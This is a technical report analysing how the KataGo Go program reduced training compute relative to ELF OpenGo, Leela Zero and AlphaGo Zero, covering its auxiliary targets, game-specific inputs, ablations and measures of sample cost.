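loss = 1.5 · winner + policy + 0.15 · opponent's reply + 1.5 · ownership, averaged over the board + 0.02 · exact score + 0.02 · distance from the score + penalty on large weights

Wu mostly guessed the weights of the new terms, because he couldn't do enough test runs to tune them. He aimed for 10% to 40% of the influence of the main terms. The ownership and score targets were still helping at the end of his comparison runs, when the networks were already about as strong as human professionals, so their benefit isn't limited to early training.

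Others had used the same information before. In 2018, the developers of another Go program, CGI, trained a network to predict similar targets from human games, which improved its predictions of the winner and made the program slightly stronger. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Crazy Zero, a self-play program by Rémi Coulom, also learned to predict territory and became superhuman at Go on limited hardware. The paper doesn't report how much the territory targets contributed.

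These targets require a finished board, so KataGo can't resign its training games as AlphaGo Zero did. Instead, if the losing side's estimated chance of winning stays below 5% for five turns in a row, it saves computation by using shorter searches and recording fewer positions, down to a tenth of the usual number when the game looks completely lost. Wu found that this takes only slightly more computation than resigning. It also avoids false results from mistaken resignations, a problem that had affected ELF OpenGo.

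*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes the ownership and opponent-move outputs as a means of speeding up training that plays no part in actual games. The score prediction does affect KataGo's play. AlphaGo Zero cared only about winning, but KataGo's search adds a small reward for a better score to the value of winning:

score reward = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, b is the width of the board and c is 0.5, later 0.4. The reward always lies between −c and c, while a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. With c = 0.5, b = 19 and an expected margin of zero, winning by 1.5 points adds about 0.03 and winning by 19.5 adds about 0.25. The curve then flattens, so the program gains little by taking risks for a huge win. Since x₀ moves with the expected result, a program that is far behind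 can still gain from finding good moves. This makes KataGo more useful in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones.

In the Jane Street post, Wu wrote that aiming for a better score also sped up learning, at least as far as his shorter early run could show. The later version of his paper presents this aim mainly as a help in handicap games and for people who use the program to analyse their own games. The paper does not test its effect on learning separately, so the evidence that it speeds up learning is much weaker than the evidence that the prediction targets do.

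### Inputs for liberties, ladders and safe territory

AlphaGo Zero's network gets the recent positions and the player to move, and it has to work out everything else. KataGo's input consists of 18 grids and ten single numbers. Most of them describe the stones, the recent moves and the rules in force, but ten of the 28 contain facts about Go that the program calculates in advance:

| Input | Number | Content |
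|---|---|---|
| Liberties | 3 grids | Stones whose group has exactly one, two or three empty points next to it |
| Ladders | 4 grids | Stones that a player can capture in a ladder, in the current position and the two before it; moves that catch the opponent in one |
| Safe territory | 2 grids | For each player, areas that stay theirs however many moves in a row the opponent makes |
| Parity | 1 number | Whether the board has an even or odd number of points, combined with komi |

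A group's liberties show how close it is to capture. In a ladder, each escape leads to another threat of capture, and the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. A short calculation can follow the forced moves to the end, but AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late because its network had to learn to carry the same information across many layers.

KataGo identifies safe territory with a version of Benson's algorithm, which can prove that an area is safe even if its owner never answers another move there. The parity input accounts for the fact that the margin changes in steps of two when the players divide all 361 points between them. Black therefore needs 185 points whether komi is 7.5 or 8.5, and this would be hard for a network to learn from wins and losses.

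Wu also shortened the end of training games. Leela Zero's networks had to learn to capture dead stones before the final count, but KataGo's training rules don't require those captures inside proven territory. After several consecutive passes, the program forbids moves in that territory, and a tiny bias makes it pass when playing on wouldn't change the score.

All these aids are game-specific, and most would not apply to chess. In Wu's tests, removing the inputs and the two changes to passing noticeably slowed learning, but these features accounted for only a small part of KataGo's total improvement.

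### A network that grows during the run

AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo used their full-size networks from the first random game. KataGo started with six blocks of 96 channels and moved up in three steps, much as Leela Zero had done. Wu estimates the cost of an evaluation as proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, which gives the relative costs below:

| Network | In use until | Cost of one evaluation, relative to the largest (calculated) | Games played |
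|---|---|---|---|
| b6×c96 | Day 0.75 | 4% | 0.4 million |
| b10×c128 | Day 1.75 | 12.5% | 0.6 million |
| b15×c192 | Day 7.5 | 42% | 1.5 million |
| b20×c256 | Day 19 | 100% | 1.7 million |

Almost a quarter of the games came from the two smallest networks. From these games the program learned basic skills, such as how to capture stones, using at most an eighth of the full-size network's compute per evaluation.

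While the smaller network was still generating games, another GPU trained a larger one on the same data, so the larger network didn't have to start from random play. KataGo switched to it when its average prediction error had fallen to the same level as the smaller network's. Braun used this approach in chess, and the change from a small network to a medium one worked repeatedly. He eventually decided when to switch by playing matches between the two networks instead of comparing their errors, because a network can fit recorded games well without playing better. Moving on to a large network gave him no clear gain, so the benefit of a larger network may depend on whether the current size is limiting the program.

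The window of recent samples used for training also grew, from 250,000 at the start to about 22 million by the end, or 9% of all the samples the run had produced. Starting with a small window discards nearly random early games quickly, and enlarging it later keeps more variety. Wu also averaged the weights of several recent snapshots to produce each candidate network. A candidate needed to win only 100 of 200 test games, a lower win rate than AlphaGo Zero required.

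Other changes were meant to make KataGo more versatile. At first only 37.5% of the games used the full board, and later half did. The program also varied komi and details of the rules, added handicap games and sometimes replayed a position with a different move. Wu doubts that this variety sped up learning much. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) tested KataGo's varied starts and alternative moves in Connect Four, a much smaller game, where they only slightly increased how much the program learned from a given amount of play.

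### What KataGo did not use

KataGo's training started from random play and used no human games, opening books or strategic advice. The ladder inputs show which stones a player can capture, but the network has to learn from its own games whether capturing them is worth a move. The ownership targets also come from those games, so they reflect the mistakes of both sides.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) added a different kind of extra target to AlphaZero. It used a perfect solver to label the best moves in Connect Four and Chomp, two games simple enough for a computer to solve. In Connect Four, this raised the share of optimal moves from 78.5% to 84.9%. The network learned from answers that its own games might never have produced. Nobody has a perfect solver for 19×19 Go, but KataGo didn't need one because the rules determine who owns every point on a finished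 board.

Human knowledge entered KataGo through Wu's choices, such as giving ladders four of the 18 input grids, which a designer who knew only the rules would be unlikely to do. AlphaGo Zero is therefore the purer demonstration of learning without human knowledge, although even its designers used the board's symmetries. KataGo's general methods don't depend on such knowledge, since they need only a search, a network and a game with a clear result.

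### When predicting the parts of an outcome helps

The ownership targets are specific to Go, but Wu draws a general rule from them. He expects that training a network to predict separate events as well as the final outcome will usually help if the outcome is the sum of those events, if it happens only when all of them happen or when any one of them does, or if it is merely closely correlated with them. His reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a prediction caused an error. If the network gets one event wrong, the correction applies to that event instead of spreading over everything that contributed to the outcome.

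Suppose a network is trained to predict whether a machine with 50 parts will work, and one broken part is enough to stop it. If the training data records only that the machine failed, it shows that at least one part broke but not which. If the data also includes the state of every part, the network can learn from a single failure which of its 50 predictions about the parts to change.

The rule is useful only if the separate events are observable and carry information that the overall result leaves out. Go meets both conditions unusually well, since every finished game provides 361 ownership labels with almost no extra computation. Wu calls the rule a heuristic and notes that little theory explains when additional targets help. His evidence comes only from Go, though the benefit didn't depend on carefully tuned weights.

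A chess result has no equally natural breakdown, because checkmate isn't the sum of results on 64 squares. Braun instead trained his chess network to predict the next move's search result and the remaining length of the game. These may correlate with the outcome, but they don't add up to it, and he hasn't tested whether they help in long self-play runs. He had to leave out the length target for games he cut off at a move limit, because their full length was unknown.

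## Compute cost: what the fifty-fold reduction measures

Wu made these changes to save computation, and he reports that KataGo matched ELF OpenGo with about one fiftieth of the computation. Compute cost here means the computation a training run uses to bring its network to a given level of play. The level matters because one program can learn the basics with far less computation than another and still need almost as much to reach top strength. The result also depends on how one counts computation and checks that two programs are equally strong.

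### GPU-years

ELF and KataGo both trained on Nvidia V100s, so the simplest measure of compute is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time they ran. Wu gives about 74 GPU-years for ELF and 1.4 for KataGo, a ratio of 53, none of which is due to better hardware.

Both figures fit the published details. ELF's figure covers its run up to the network that Facebook released. KataGo's run lasted 19 days, with 16 GPUs playing games for the first two days and 24 after that, which comes to 440 GPU-days. Two more GPUs tested new networks against old ones, a third trained the current network, and a fourth trained the next larger network for part of the run. These add about 65 GPU-days, which brings the total to 1.4 GPU-years.

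The ratio depends on how much of ELF's training is counted. Counting all 16 days gives a ratio of 63. Counting only the nine days ELF took to become superhuman gives 35, but this understates the reduction, because KataGo would also have needed less time to match the weaker network ELF had by then.

Neither figure includes the compute used to develop the method. KataGo's shorter run in February 2019 used about 0.6 more GPU-years. Wu also trained ten versions with parts removed or changed, for about two days each. If these used the same hardware as the first two days of the main run, they took about 1.1 GPU-years, and together with the February run they used more compute than the main run. ELF's 74 GPU-years leave out the April 2018 run and the researchers' other tests.

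AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years can't be compared directly with either figure because the chip is different. AlphaZero's total compute and the speed of a TPU relative to a V100 are both so uncertain that KataGo could have used anywhere from 27 to 1,000 times less compute than AlphaZero. Their relative strength also couldn't be tested in a match.

### Counting network evaluations

GPU-years depend partly on how busy the engineers keep their processors. Wu's second measure is meant to remove this effect by counting network evaluations, each weighted by network size.

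The weight is b × c², because most of the computation is in the 3×3 filters. A layer with c input channels and c output channels does 9 × c² multiplications at every point of the board. An evaluation by KataGo's smallest network (6 × 96² = 55,296) counts as about 1/24 of one by its largest (20 × 256² = 1,310,720). Wu converts everything into evaluations by a b20×c256 network, the size that ELF used throughout, so an evaluation by Leela Zero's final b40×c256 network counts as two.

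Wu counted KataGo's evaluations at each network size. For ELF, he estimated the evaluations per game by multiplying the average length of the published games by 1,600 playouts a move and subtracting 20%. He subtracted the 20% because the search can reach the same position through different orders of moves, and the program can then reuse the earlier result. At about 140 moves a game, ELF would have used roughly 3.1 trillion evaluations by the time it produced the released network. One fiftieth of that, for KataGo, would be about 60 billion.

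The second measure also gives a ratio of about 50. Since it ignores the speed of the code and the first measure includes it, both programs must have got a similar number of weighted evaluations from each GPU. KataGo's advantage therefore comes mostly from needing fewer evaluations, or ones that took less compute, rather than from faster code. The count slightly overstates KataGo's compute, because Wu treated every evaluation as full-board, although at least half of the training games used smaller boards.

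### Checking that the programs were equally strong

To compare strength, Wu built a common rating scale from about 21,000 games. He took roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to 225 and played about 45 games between each pair fewer than 35 versions apart. He then added KataGo networks from different stages of training and ELF's final network, which he ran inside Leela Zero's search program.

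He chose opponents so that most games would be informative. He scheduled each pairing with a frequency proportional to p × (1 − p), where p was one side's chance of winning. An even match (weight 0.25) therefore came up about five times as often as one that a side would win 95% of the time (weight about 0.05). Both sides searched 1,600 playouts a move and chose their first 20 moves with some randomness to avoid repeating openings.

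On this scale, KataGo's final network was 76 Elo points above ELF, and its strongest 15-block network, from day 7.5, was 329 points below ELF. Nearly two thirds of the GPU time for self-play therefore went into gaining the last 400 points, and KataGo's compute would be much lower in a comparison at a slightly lower strength.

Wu also played three matches of 400 games against ELF, this time using ELF's own search program. Both sides ran on a single V100:

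| Conditions | KataGo's wins | Elo difference, with two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts a move, one position at a time | 239 of 400 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds a move, ELF evaluating 16 positions at a time | 246 of 400 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds a move, ELF evaluating 32 positions at a time | 254 of 400 | 96 ± 37 |

In the second match, ELF used the nine seconds for 16,000 playouts, ten times as many as in the first. The third match gave ELF larger batches, which made it faster, and shortened KataGo's time correspondingly. The results are similar, so KataGo's lead doesn't depend on short searches or on counting playouts instead of seconds.

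Each margin is larger than its statistical error, but KataGo isn't clearly the better player in general. In a later forum post, Wu, writing as lightvector, warned that hardware and implementation details can change a program's speed by a factor of two, which is "easily more than 100 Elo". He expected each program to win a decent number of games against the other. The fifty-fold claim only requires the two to be about equal, and the matches support that well.

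KataGo also had a disadvantage here, because it had trained on many board sizes and ELF on only one. In the February version of his paper, Wu reported a test run that trained only on the 19×19 board. It learned slightly more slowly at first than the mixed-size run but ended slightly stronger at 19×19, and the gap was growing.

### Why the saving over Leela Zero is smaller

Wu estimates that KataGo reduced compute by about a factor of 10 relative to Leela Zero. Leela Zero's volunteers used all kinds of graphics cards, so there is no GPU-year figure to compare, and the estimate relies on weighted evaluations alone. It is also rougher than the estimate for ELF because some of Leela Zero's training data had disappeared from the internet, and Wu had to estimate the missing compute from the data on either side of the gap.

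Other differences make Leela Zero look more compute-efficient than it was. It trained partly on games from ELF's early networks, and Wu didn't count the compute used to produce them. Its last networks also had 40 blocks and took twice as long to evaluate. Wu's ratings gave every program the same number of playouts, so they included the larger networks' extra strength without accounting for the extra time.

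Leela Zero also benefited from a longer run, which lasted years, whereas ELF's took about two weeks. When thousands of processors play at once, many games finish before the program has learned anything from the others, and a slow run loses less efficiency this way. KataGo, like ELF, had a short run and a 20-block network, but it still used a tenth of the compute that Leela Zero did.

The first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's run contained bugs that slowed its learning, so the comparison exaggerates KataGo's advantage at low levels of play. Wu still thinks the comparison favours Leela Zero overall. In his Jane Street post on the second run, he describes Leela Zero's curve as "likely depicted quite over-favorably", except in the very earliest part.

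### From 5 to 50

The claim was much smaller at first. The February 2019 version of Wu's paper estimated a saving of about 5x over Leela Zero at a level near or just above the best humans, and 30x to 100x at amateur levels. Its table of selected networks shows how quickly the ratio fell as the programs improved:

| Approximate level | Leela Zero: evaluations (rating) | KataGo, February run: evaluations (rating) | Ratio (calculated) |
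|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 46 billion (−295) | 0.56 billion (−260) | 82 |
| Top amateur | 85 billion (259) | 2.5 billion (206) | 34 |
| Strong professional or better | 157 billion (774) | 30 billion (767) | 5 |

Leela Zero's early bugs explain some of this decline, but KataGo's improvement was also slowing. From the second row to the third, its evaluations rose twelvefold while Leela Zero's less than doubled. Wu acknowledged diminishing returns near the end and warned that some of his methods might need changing in a longer run.

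The second run, in May and June 2019, resolved much of that concern. According to the project's own history of its training runs, KataGo passed the February result after three and a half days and about 80 GPU-days. The whole February run had used 30 to 35 GPUs for a week, or 210 to 245 GPU-days, so the second run was about two and a half to three times as efficient up to that point. Wu credited "some major bugfixes and minor optimizations". The hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, were also much better, according to the project history.

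The move from 5x to 50x overstates the improvement because the baseline changed from Leela Zero to ELF. Relative to Leela Zero, the estimate rose from about 5x to about 10x, and the later figure refers to stronger play. The February run never reached ELF's strength, so only the June run could be compared with ELF at the same level.

### What each technique contributed

To find out where the saving came from, Wu ran ablations, which are training runs with one component removed. Each lasted about two days and used 2.5 billion weighted evaluations. He rated the resulting networks together in about 147,000 games, on a scale separate from the one he used for ELF and Leela Zero.

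| Component removed | Rating at the end | Saving from having the component | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main run) | 1,329 | 1.00x | |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37x | General |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25x | General |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60x | General |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30x | General |
| Prediction of ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65x | Game-specific |
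| Inputs such as liberties and ladders, and the changes to passing | 1,168 | 1.55x | Game-specific |

Without global pooling, for example, the program reached a rating of 1,153 after 2.5 billion evaluations. A factor of 1.60 means that the full version reached that rating after about 1.6 billion evaluations.

Multiplying the six factors gives about 9.1. The four general methods account for a factor of 3.6, and the two game-specific rows account for a factor of 2.6. Most of KataGo's measured gain therefore came from methods that use no facts about Go, though the split depends on whether the ownership and score targets count as game-specific. These targets use the way Go is scored, but Wu thinks the idea behind them, predicting the parts of an outcome, applies more widely. Counting them as general would change the two factors to 5.9 and 1.55.

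The product is only an estimate of the methods' combined effect, because Wu never removed two of them at once. Some methods may address the same problem. Playout cap randomization and the ownership targets, for example, both help a network that has too few game results. Removing one may do little harm while the other is still there, but removing both could do far more harm than the product of their two factors indicates, in which case 9.1 is too low. If two methods work only in combination, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit, so the product counts that benefit twice.

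The settings may also bias the results. Wu chose them for the complete system and kept nearly all of them the same in every run. A program without one component might do better with other settings, and the component would then look less valuable. In the February tests, for instance, doubling the training window made up part of what the program lost without an early form of playout cap randomization.

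The ablations also stopped early. KataGo switched to its 15-block network after 1.75 days, so the ablations cover little more than the two smallest networks, and its best 10-block network was still 850 Elo points below ELF. The factors therefore apply only to the first part of KataGo's rise in strength, while the fifty-fold figure applies to the whole rise. Wu observed that global pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and predicting replies had little effect at first but became more useful later, so he suspects that 9.1 is an underestimate.

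### The remaining factor of about 5.5

Dividing 50 by 9.1 leaves a factor of about 5.5 that the ablations don't explain. If the six techniques account for all of it, the factor by which each reduces compute would have to be about a third larger over the full run than in the first two days. Global pooling, for example, would have to reduce compute by 2.1x instead of 1.6x. That is possible for the methods whose benefit was still growing, but Wu didn't have the resources to run the ablations for longer.

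The ablations also didn't remove all of KataGo's savings, because every run kept the growing network, which ELF didn't have. If KataGo had played all 4.2 million of its games with the largest network, at the same number of evaluations per game, self-play would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute. This is only a rough estimate of the saving, since a large network might have learned more from the early games.

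The table only partly covers another difference, the number of playouts per move. When Wu removed playout cap randomization, he replaced it with fixed limits between 100 and 600, whereas ELF searched 1,600 playouts for every move. None of his runs measured how much compute ELF's much longer searches took or how much they improved its policy.

Wu attributes some of the gap to infrastructure and implementation. ELF and KataGo performed a similar number of weighted evaluations per GPU, so a large difference in raw speed is unlikely. But ELF may still have lost efficiency by spreading its work over 2,000 processors, since several new networks arrived during each of its hour-long games. KataGo ran on at most 28 GPUs, so fewer games were in progress at any time. Wu would have had to repeat ELF's run on hardware of the same size to measure this effect, and he couldn't afford to.

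How much of the remaining factor counts as progress also depends on how well ELF was tuned. It was probably not well tuned for minimizing computation. Tian and colleagues set out to reproduce DeepMind's method faithfully and tested only a few settings. They observed large swings in strength during training and concluded that the method "may require much tuning".

The ELF researchers also suggested that training for 250,000 steps at each of the three learning rates, instead of 500,000, could have given similar performance. The shorter run would have taken about 44 GPU-years, which would reduce KataGo's advantage from about 50-fold to about 31-fold. They didn't try it, so this is a guess from the shape of their curves, but a simple change of schedule could account for a sizeable part of the 5.5.

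KataGo also became two and a half to three times as efficient between February and June, through bug fixes, better settings and some further improvements. Some of that gain therefore came from correcting mistakes rather than from a new way of learning. ELF's researchers had no second full run in which to look for similar savings in their documented system.

Leela Zero offers a rough check because its method was close to ELF's but its training history was different. Wu's factors of 50 and 10 imply that Leela Zero needed only about a fifth as much computation as ELF to reach the same strength, even without KataGo's new techniques. The true difference was smaller, because Leela Zero started with small networks, as KataGo did, and borrowed ELF's games. Still, KataGo's tenfold advantage over Leela Zero is close to the factor of 9.1 from the ablations, which suggests that KataGo's new techniques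 reduced computation roughly tenfold and that much of the rest of the fifty-fold reduction came from the way ELF was run.

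## Sample cost: how many games were needed

Sample cost here means the amount of play used in a training run, counted in games unless otherwise stated. KataGo used about one fifth as many games as ELF OpenGo, but only about one fiftieth of the computation. The two ratios can differ because designers choose how much search to run for each move.

### Few games with much search, or many with little

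Suppose two programs each use 32 billion network evaluations to play 200-move games. One searches 160,000 playouts before each move and finishes 1,000 games. The other plays moves straight from its policy, with one evaluation per move, and finishes 160 million games. Both use the same amount of compute, but the second program's sample cost, measured in games, is 160,000 times as high.

Neither design would be sensible. The searching program has only 1,000 game results to learn to judge positions from, and the other has no search to improve its policy. With unlimited computation, however, a program would need no training games. It could play perfectly by searching Go to the end from the empty board, because the rules already determine the best move.

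*Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (Moerland, Deichler and colleagues, 2020) tested this trade-off on three simple control tasks, using AlphaGo Zero's method and a perfect simulator. In one task, the program steered a simulated car to a ball. Every run had 270 minutes of computation, and the researchers varied the number of playouts before each action. The program completed 93 episodes (attempts at the task, equivalent to games) with 128 playouts, 332 with 32, and 750 with 16. The runs with 32 playouts performed best at the end.

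The policy after 93 episodes with 128 playouts looked much like the policy after 170 episodes with 32. If the episodes were equally long, the 128-playout search saved almost half the episodes but used more than twice as many playouts in total. The comparison is based on pictures of how certain the policy was, so the numbers are only illustrative. With 16 playouts, the policy settled quickly but on worse behaviour.

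There is also a mathematical version of the trade-off. Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019), in *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, analysed a simpler method that stores its value estimates in a table. If an episode has H steps and the program looks h steps ahead, the guaranteed limit on the number of episodes in which it still plays noticeably below its best is proportional to

(H − h) / h

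For a 200-step episode, this expression is 199 when the program looks one step ahead, 19 when it looks ten steps ahead and zero when it looks all the way to the end. But the computation per episode grows with the number of states the program can reach within h steps, which in Go quickly becomes enormous as h increases. The limit also depends on the total number of states, so it gives no usable number of games for Go.

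The best amount of search varies a lot in practice. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) describes a program that learned Othello from 250,000 games without search, using it only in test games. Programs that searched during training couldn't match it in the same two hours of computation, or with only 12,000 games. When they also played 250,000 games, the search helped a little. For AlphaZero on the full Go board, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 4, 16, 64 and 256 playouts a move and found that 16 gave the most efficient learning, far fewer than the 800 or so that Forsten's informal tests had favoured for training the policy. A low number of games may therefore reflect long searches more than efficient learning.

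### Games, positions or playouts

Games are the natural unit to count, but a researcher could also count the positions a program records or the playouts it searches. Reinforcement learning research has no single convention for which to count when a program has a simulator.

Much of the theory measures sample cost in calls to a simulator. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulator, or "generative model", that takes any state and action and returns one sample of what happens next. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures sample cost the same way and credits Kearns and Singh with first studying the setting in 1999. Adding a position to a Go search tree takes one such call, so the number of calls is close to the number of playouts. Efroni and colleagues instead count the episodes the program plays and treat lookahead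 as computation.

The second convention is more useful for Go. The theory of simulator queries is about a learner that has to estimate the probability of each outcome from samples. A Go program already has the rules, and every move has one result. Counting each playout as a sample would therefore make sample cost another measure of computation.

Some Go research measures sample cost in simulator evaluations. On a 9×9 board, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, KLENT, needed 800 million evaluations to reach a level that took AlphaZero 3.2 to 4 billion. KLENT therefore used a fifth to a quarter as many evaluations, but this ratio doesn't show how many fewer games it played. In chess, Braun avoids this problem by reporting several units. His 2.5-day run took an estimated 100 billion playouts and trained the network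 on 836.6 million positions, counting repeats.

The choice of unit makes a large difference for the Go programs too:

| | AlphaGo Zero, short run | AlphaGo Zero, long run | ELF OpenGo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 20 million | 4.2 million |
| Recorded positions | about 1 billion | about 5.8 billion | about 2.8 billion | 241 million |
| Playouts (calculated) | about 1.6 trillion | about 9.3 trillion | about 4.5 trillion | about 0.35 trillion |
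| Positions drawn in training, counting repeats | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion | 3.1 billion | 0.95 billion |

The middle two rows assume 200 moves a game for AlphaGo Zero and 140 for ELF. For KataGo, Wu published the number of recorded positions, and the playout estimate counts one full search and three fast searches for each recorded position. KataGo used about a fifth as many games as ELF, a twelfth as many recorded positions and a thirteenth as many playouts. The saving in positions drawn for training was smaller, at about threefold.

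### Why games fell less than computation

The reduction in games was closer to fourfold than fivefold. ELF had played only about 17 million games when it produced the network that Facebook released, and KataGo matched that network with about a quarter as many.

ELF also trained less on each game. It drew about 150 positions per game, compared with about 230 for KataGo and 290 for AlphaGo Zero's short run, so its 20 million games are not a good estimate of how many the basic method requires. However, Tian and colleagues found that training more on fewer games made their program worse.

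AlphaGo Zero's short run is a better comparison, and KataGo played only 14% fewer games than that run. No one could play the two programs against each other, so their final strengths may differ, but we can compare how many games each needed to surpass the best humans. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 of its 72 hours of training. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million games by then, and Wu rates KataGo as superhuman after the same number. This suggests that the number of games needed to surpass the best humans hardly changed between 2017 and 2019.

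Wu used playout cap randomization, which gives most moves only a short search, to play more games with the same computation rather than to minimise the number of games. Ownership targets, by contrast, reduce the number of games needed, because they let the network learn more from each result. Most of KataGo's advantage over AlphaGo Zero's design comes from using less computation per game.

### KataGo's milestones

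Wu gives the number of games that KataGo had played when it finished with each network size, along with a rough label for the strength of the best network of that size. The labels apply to searches of 1,600 nodes a move:

| Network | Games so far | Recorded positions so far | Share of self-play GPU time (calculated) | Elo relative to ELF | Wu's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6×c96 | 0.4 million | 23 million | 3% | −1,276 | Strong or top amateur |
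| b10×c128 | 1.0 million | 55 million | 6% | −850 | Strong professional |
| b15×c192 | 2.5 million | 140 million | 37% | −329 | Superhuman |
| b20×c256 | 4.2 million | 241 million | 100% | +76 | Superhuman |

KataGo reached the level of a strong professional after 24% of the games in its training run but only 6% of the GPU time. A million games took about 30 GPU-days at the start and about 160 with the largest network, because the later games used bigger networks and longer searches.

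The table gives only upper limits on the number of games needed for each level. KataGo may have become superhuman well before 2.5 million games, after it switched to the 15-block network. The network also grew during training, so the table doesn't show how strong a full-size network would have been after one million games.

### What one KataGo game contains

Games within the same KataGo run provided different amounts of experience because the board size varied. At most half of them, or about two million, were on the full 19×19 board. The rest were on boards from 9×9 to 18×18, with an average area of about 231 points, or 64% of the full board.

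The network also learned from games on smaller boards, so counting only the full-board games would understate the sample cost. But a 9×9 game shouldn't count as much as a 19×19 game, because it has fewer moves and fewer ownership labels.

KataGo gave most moves only a fast search and did not use them as training samples. It recorded about 57 positions per game, whereas ELF could train on every move.

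Some recorded positions were not part of any finished game. In 2.5% of positions, KataGo tried an alternative move and ran a full search on the resulting position. The search supplied the policy target and an estimate of the winner, while the ownership and score targets stayed blank. In 5% of games, KataGo returned to an early position, chose an unusual move and played a new game from there.

Other programs change what counts as a game even more. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that a full-board game often exceeds 250 moves and describes methods that shorten games by starting them from positions in the middle of earlier ones. On a 9×9 board, one of these methods, Go-Exploit, learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of play. Many of its games skip the opening, so a count of them wouldn't be comparable with AlphaGo Zero's.

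### Splitting the factor of fifty

KataGo's published settings allow a rough split of its fifty-fold saving over ELF into fewer games, less search per move and smaller networks:

| | ELF OpenGo | KataGo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 20 million | 4.2 million | 4.8x |
| Network evaluations per move | 1,280 | 400 | 3.2x |
| Average cost of an evaluation, relative to b20×c256 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.7x |
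| Product | | | about 26x |

ELF used 1,600 playouts per move, and Wu deducts 20% for repeated positions, which leaves 1,280 evaluations. KataGo's 400 is the average under its later settings, which searched 1,000 nodes on a quarter of the moves and 200 on the rest. Its searches were shorter in the first two days, but this barely affects the total because the networks used then were small and account for very little of it.

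Playing fewer games reduced the total compute by a factor of about five, and using less compute per game reduced it by another factor of ten. The published settings directly account for only about a factor of five in the compute per game, leaving a factor of about two that they don't directly account for.

Small boards may explain some of the savings, since they make games shorter. When half the games use the full board, the average board area is 18% smaller than 19×19. If the number of moves is proportional to the area, this would reduce the average number of moves per game by a factor of about 1.2. Wu's count includes no further adjustment for small boards.

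But KataGo plays its games to the end, while ELF resigns. KataGo recorded 57 positions per game, which implies an average of at least 200 moves after allowing for the extra positions it searched on the side. ELF averaged about 140 moves, so KataGo's games were probably longer, despite the small boards. Correcting for this, and using the 17 million games that ELF had played by the time of its released network, reduces the 26 to about 16 and leaves an unexplained factor of about three.

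The most likely explanation is that KataGo's searches needed far fewer new evaluations than their node limits. KataGo stops a search when its tree reaches a set number of nodes, and part of that tree may already exist from the previous move. Suppose a full search builds 1,000 nodes and 60% of them lie under the move that KataGo plays. The next search can start with those 600 nodes. If it is a fast search with a limit of 200, it needs no new evaluations. If the share stayed at 60%, the next two fast searches would start with 360 and 216 nodes and also need none. The next full search would start with about 130 nodes and add 870. These four moves would take 870 new evaluations instead of 1,600, a reduction of about 1.8x.

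KataGo may not have reused its search tree this way in training. Wu lists tree reuse among the settings he turned on for the games that tested new networks, which implies it was normally off in self-play. Fast searches may have been an exception, because he also changed some of their settings to make their moves stronger. Even without keeping the tree, a program can save almost as many evaluations by storing the network's outputs and looking them up when it reaches the same position again.

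The calculation above also doesn't account for repeated positions in KataGo's searches. Deducting 20% for them, as Wu does for ELF, would give a further reduction of 1.25x, or about 2.3x in total with the reuse in the example. Near the end of a game, some playouts also reach finished positions, which can be scored from the rules without the network.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of saving was present from the start. Wu puts the computation used in about two days at 2.5 billion weighted evaluations, but the search limits and the 55 million positions recorded by day 1.75 would imply about 4.5 billion. Something was therefore reducing evaluations by almost half while KataGo was still using its small networks.

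The split is uncertain, but this doesn't cast doubt on the fifty-fold figure itself, which the GPU-years also support. Wu calls his measure of computation "crude", and ELF's average game length is also an estimate, so a factor of two or three in this calculation could have several small causes.

### The remaining gap to a human player

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) estimated that Lee Sedol had "probably played around 50,000 games in his entire life". The version of AlphaGo he faced had learned from 160,000 human games and then, by the paper's estimate, played 100 million or more games against itself, about 2,000 times Lee's total.

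They give no source for the 50,000, which would mean five games a day for 27 years. That is possible if it includes many fast games, but it seems more likely to be too high than too low. Taking it as given, the gap looks like this:

| Program and stage | Games | Multiple of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, strong professional | 1.0 million | 20 |
| KataGo, superhuman | 2.5 million | 50 |
| KataGo, full run | 4.2 million | 84 |
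| AlphaGo Zero, short run | 4.9 million | 98 |
| ELF OpenGo, full run | 20 million | 400 |

The first row is probably the fairest comparison, since Lee was a professional rather than a superhuman player. By that measure, KataGo needed at most about 20 times as many games as Lee. Tian and colleagues wrote that ELF needed "orders of magnitude more games" than professionals, which is true but would overstate the gap for KataGo. Most of the narrowing since the original AlphaGo came from AlphaGo Zero's short run.

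Lake and colleagues also asked what it would take to build a professional-level program that learns from only 50,000 games. KataGo fell far short of that goal, as its smallest network needed 400,000 games to reach its best strength, which was amateur level. At a steady pace, KataGo would have played the first 50,000 of those games in little more than two hours.

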